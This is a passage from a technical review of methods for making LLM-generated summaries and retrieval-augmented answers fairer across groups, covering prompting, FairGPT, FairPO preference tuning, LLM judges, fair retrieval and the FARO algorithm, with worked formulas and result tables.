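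The two studies of model size conflict less than they seem to. Five of the six families that Li and colleagues tested had only two models, so no middle-sized model could score best. In the sixth, Llama 2, the 13B model had a slightly better Equal Coverage score than the 70B model. Size is therefore a poor guide when choosing a summarizer. The newest models in any of these studies date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

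### Prompts, temperature and length

The easiest intervention is to ask for a fair summary. When Zhang and colleagues added a definition of fairness to GPT-3.5 Turbo's prompt, the share of unfair summaries (BUR) fell from 51.11% to 47.48% on the Claritin tweets and from 72.67% to 67.04% on the election tweets. It barely changed on Yelp, from 21.80% to 21.73%.

The *decoding temperature* controls how often a model picks less probable words. On the Claritin tweets, BUR and UER fell as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but higher temperatures can make a summary harder to read. Summaries of three sentences were fairer than those of five sentences or of only one, which leaves little room for two groups' views.

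Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi later tested prompting in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025). Asking three small models for fair summaries improved Equal Coverage by 6 to 9%, but another language model usually chose the original summaries over the new ones. On relevance, the originals' winning rate was 51 percentage points higher for Gemma 2, but only six points higher for Mistral.

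In the news study, Huang and colleagues tried four prompts. The most consistent one gave step-by-step instructions, such as identifying the different viewpoints and representing them proportionally. Telling the models each publisher's political leaning made results worse. The prompts had little effect on the tone toward named people and organizations, but in all three families they reduced the share of names that the summaries kept, so a model can apparently make a summary more even by leaving things out.

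All of these settings change how probable a balanced summary is. None of them prevents the model from writing an unbalanced one.

### Selecting equal numbers from each group

An extractive system can guarantee a group's share because it can count the items it selects. *Fair Summarization* (Bagheri Nezhad, Bandyapadhyay and Agrawal, 2024) presents two such systems for tweets from two dialect groups.

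FairExtract represents each tweet as a vector and divides the collection into *fairlets*, the smallest sets with the desired mix of groups. For an equal mix, each fairlet is a pair with one tweet from each group, and the method pairs tweets whose vectors are close together. It then clusters the pairs and puts the central pair of each cluster in the summary. Three clusters give a summary of six tweets, three from each group.

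FairGPT prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick equal numbers of tweets from the two groups. The model sometimes copies only part of a tweet, so FairGPT finds the original with the longest matching sequence and uses its full text. It then checks that at least half of each sentence matches the original and that the two groups have equal counts. If either check fails, it prompts the model again. Across 75 summaries, it needed an average of 1.6 repetitions and never more than ten.

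Both systems achieve what Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues call perfect fairness, a score of 1 on

$$F = 1 - \frac{|N_1 - N_2|}{k},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of tweets from each group and $k$ is the total. Perfect fairness therefore means equal representation. The test collections had 30 tweets from each group, so equal counts were also proportional. But if one group had written twice as many tweets as the other, an exactly proportional summary would score only 0.67.

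The score doesn't depend on what the tweets say, so picking three tweets at random from each group also scores 1. This makes random picking a useful baseline for quality. FairExtract was only slightly better than random picking on four of five automatic quality measures and slightly worse on the fifth. FairGPT was clearly better than random picking and close to a GPT-3.5 summarizer without the fairness check (0.644 versus 0.668 on one quality measure).

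The ordinary summarizers scored between 0.68 and 0.73 for fairness, about the same as the 0.70 average from drawing six of the 60 tweets at random. These scores are therefore no evidence that the summarizers disfavored either group. With six places and two equal groups, BUR at τ = 0.8 requires three tweets from each group, which a random draw achieves only a third of the time.

FairGPT's loop could also work with abstractive summaries, by measuring BUR after each attempt and retrying until a summary passes. If every attempt had the same independent chance of passing, GPT-4 would need about four attempts for a set of Amazon reviews and about 31 for a court transcript. However, the loop would guarantee only the *estimated* shares, and repeated attempts would tend to select summaries that pass because of errors in the attribution method.

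### Training against a fairness measure

Training can build a preference for balance into the model itself. FairPO, the main subject of the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, uses *preference tuning*, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the better one more probable and the worse one less so. FairPO creates the pairs as follows:

1. Generate a summary and find the groups that it covers most and least.
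2. Remove some documents by the most covered group, up to 10% of the set, and generate a second summary.
3. Do the same with the least covered group to get a third.
4. Of the three summaries, mark the one with the best Equal Coverage as preferred and the one with the worst as rejected.

FairPO also gives more weight to preferred summaries that offset the model's usual lean. For each group, the weight is

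$$w = \frac{2}{1 + (O/U)^{C/T}},$$

where $O$ and $U$ measure how strongly recent summaries over- and underrepresented the group, $C$ is positive if this summary overrepresents it and negative if it underrepresents it, and $T$ is a constant. Suppose underrepresentation has been twice as strong as overrepresentation, so $O/U$ is one half. A summary that favors the group, with $C/T = 1$, gets a weight of 1.33, and one that disfavors it equally gets 0.67. The final weight is the average over all groups.

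The table shows results averaged over reviews and two collections of tweets, in percentage points, where zero is fairest.

| Model | Equal Coverage: original | Prompt | FairPO | Coverage Parity: original | Prompt | FairPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.14 | 4.80 | 4.53 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.12 | 4.68 | 4.04 | 1.57 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.11 | 4.78 | 4.15 | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

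FairPO reduced the consistent lean by 62 to 73%, but the average imbalance within a summary by only 12 to 21%. Most of the gain therefore comes from imbalances that cancel out across summaries, and someone who reads one summary sees only a small improvement. FairPO's weights seem to account for much of the effect on the lean, since the lean was at least 50% larger in every model after ordinary preference tuning on the same pairs.

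Unlike prompting, FairPO did not reduce the quality of the summaries. Human annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and ordinary preference tuning's fairer in nine. Li and colleagues report that the difference is significant, but if each of the 27 decided pairs were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. They also trained and tested each model on the same kind of text, so it is unclear whether training on reviews would make news summaries fairer.

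### Language models that rank summaries

Another option is to generate several summaries and have a language model choose the fairest. In the news study, Huang and colleagues had the largest model in each family make pairwise comparisons of the summaries from all models in that family. The chosen Llama 3 summaries had a smaller gap between political leanings and were otherwise about as fair as before. The selection changed little for Qwen 2.5. It brought the political mix of the Gemma 3 summaries closer to that of the sources but made most other measures worse.

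The order of the candidates can also affect a judge's choice. To limit this, Li and colleagues had their quality judge compare every pair of summaries in both orders and counted only consistent verdicts. But a consistent judge can still be wrong about fairness, and if all the candidates are unbalanced, the winner will be too. FairGPT avoids both problems by counting labels and rejecting any summary whose counts fail its test.

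### Fair retrieval before generation

When a model writes from retrieved documents, ordinary ranking methods can make the retrieval step fair. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, tested whether fair retrieval also leads to fairer use of sources in the answer. They combined three retrievers with four language models and ran the 12 systems on seven personalization tasks, such as writing a headline in the style of a journalist's earlier articles.

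Their method replaces the fixed ranking with a random one. Each position goes to one of the remaining documents with probability

$$\Pr(d) \propto e^{s_d^{\alpha}},$$

where $s_d$ is the document's retrieval score, rescaled to lie between 1 and 2. For two documents with scores of 2 and 1.8, the better one comes first 55% of the time if α = 1, 68% if α = 2 and almost always if α = 8. A smaller α therefore spreads exposure more evenly.

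Moderate randomness in retrieval rarely hurt the answers and sometimes improved them slightly. In the two tasks with detailed results, almost fully random retrieval made all 12 systems worse, in most cases significantly. Fairer retrieval usually led to more even use of sources, which Kim and Diaz measured by checking which retrieved documents supported the answer. But if only a few of the documents were useful, the model relied on those and could use sources less evenly than they were retrieved.

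This method aims to give individual documents of similar usefulness equal exposure. Like adding noise to a ranking, it uses no group labels and evens out exposure only on average, so an answer with five documents will often include none from a small group.

Zhao and colleagues tested group balance directly, with 200 political questions and equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements to retrieve from. The models were asked to choose between a liberal and a conservative answer. The published bias scores count a refusal as zero, so models that often refuse look more balanced than their answers are. Dividing each score by the fraction of questions answered gives the lean of the answers alone, where −1 means all were liberal.

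| Model | Answered, no documents | Lean | Answered, five documents | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | −0.72 | 100% | −0.25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | −0.91 | 67% | −0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | −0.65 | 96% | −0.38 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | −0.80 | 100% | −0.42 |

Retrieval from a balanced collection made all four models' answers more balanced, but they still leaned liberal. Compared with an equal split, the ratios for conservative answers ranged from 0.58 to just under 0.80, so every model would fail a 0.8 threshold. Part of the remaining lean may come from the retriever, whose first result was liberal 56% of the time.

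Retrieval from a skewed collection can make a model's answers more skewed. In a test with questions about historical figures, about three quarters of the biographies in the collection were of men. Llama 3.1 chose a man 54% of the time without documents and 83% of the time with five retrieved biographies.

Zhao and colleagues developed an algorithm called FARO to correct the answers. Using the model's estimated sensitivity to each position, it adds a bonus to the relevance scores of one group's documents and finds the best arrangement for each question. It tries 81 bonus sizes and keeps the most relevant result whose predicted average bias is at most 0.1 in either direction. FARO substantially reduced the bias in most settings, but the limit applies to a prediction averaged over all the questions, so it doesn't guarantee that the bias in any single answer will be small.

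FARO can also require an unbalanced set of documents. Suppose a model's own lean is −0.25 and the influence of all positions adds up to 0.5. If the mix is the same in every position, about 65% of the documents must be conservative to bring the predicted bias up to −0.1. Liberal documents would then have a ratio of 0.7 in the retrieved set, so the set that gives acceptable answers would fail BUR at τ = 0.8.
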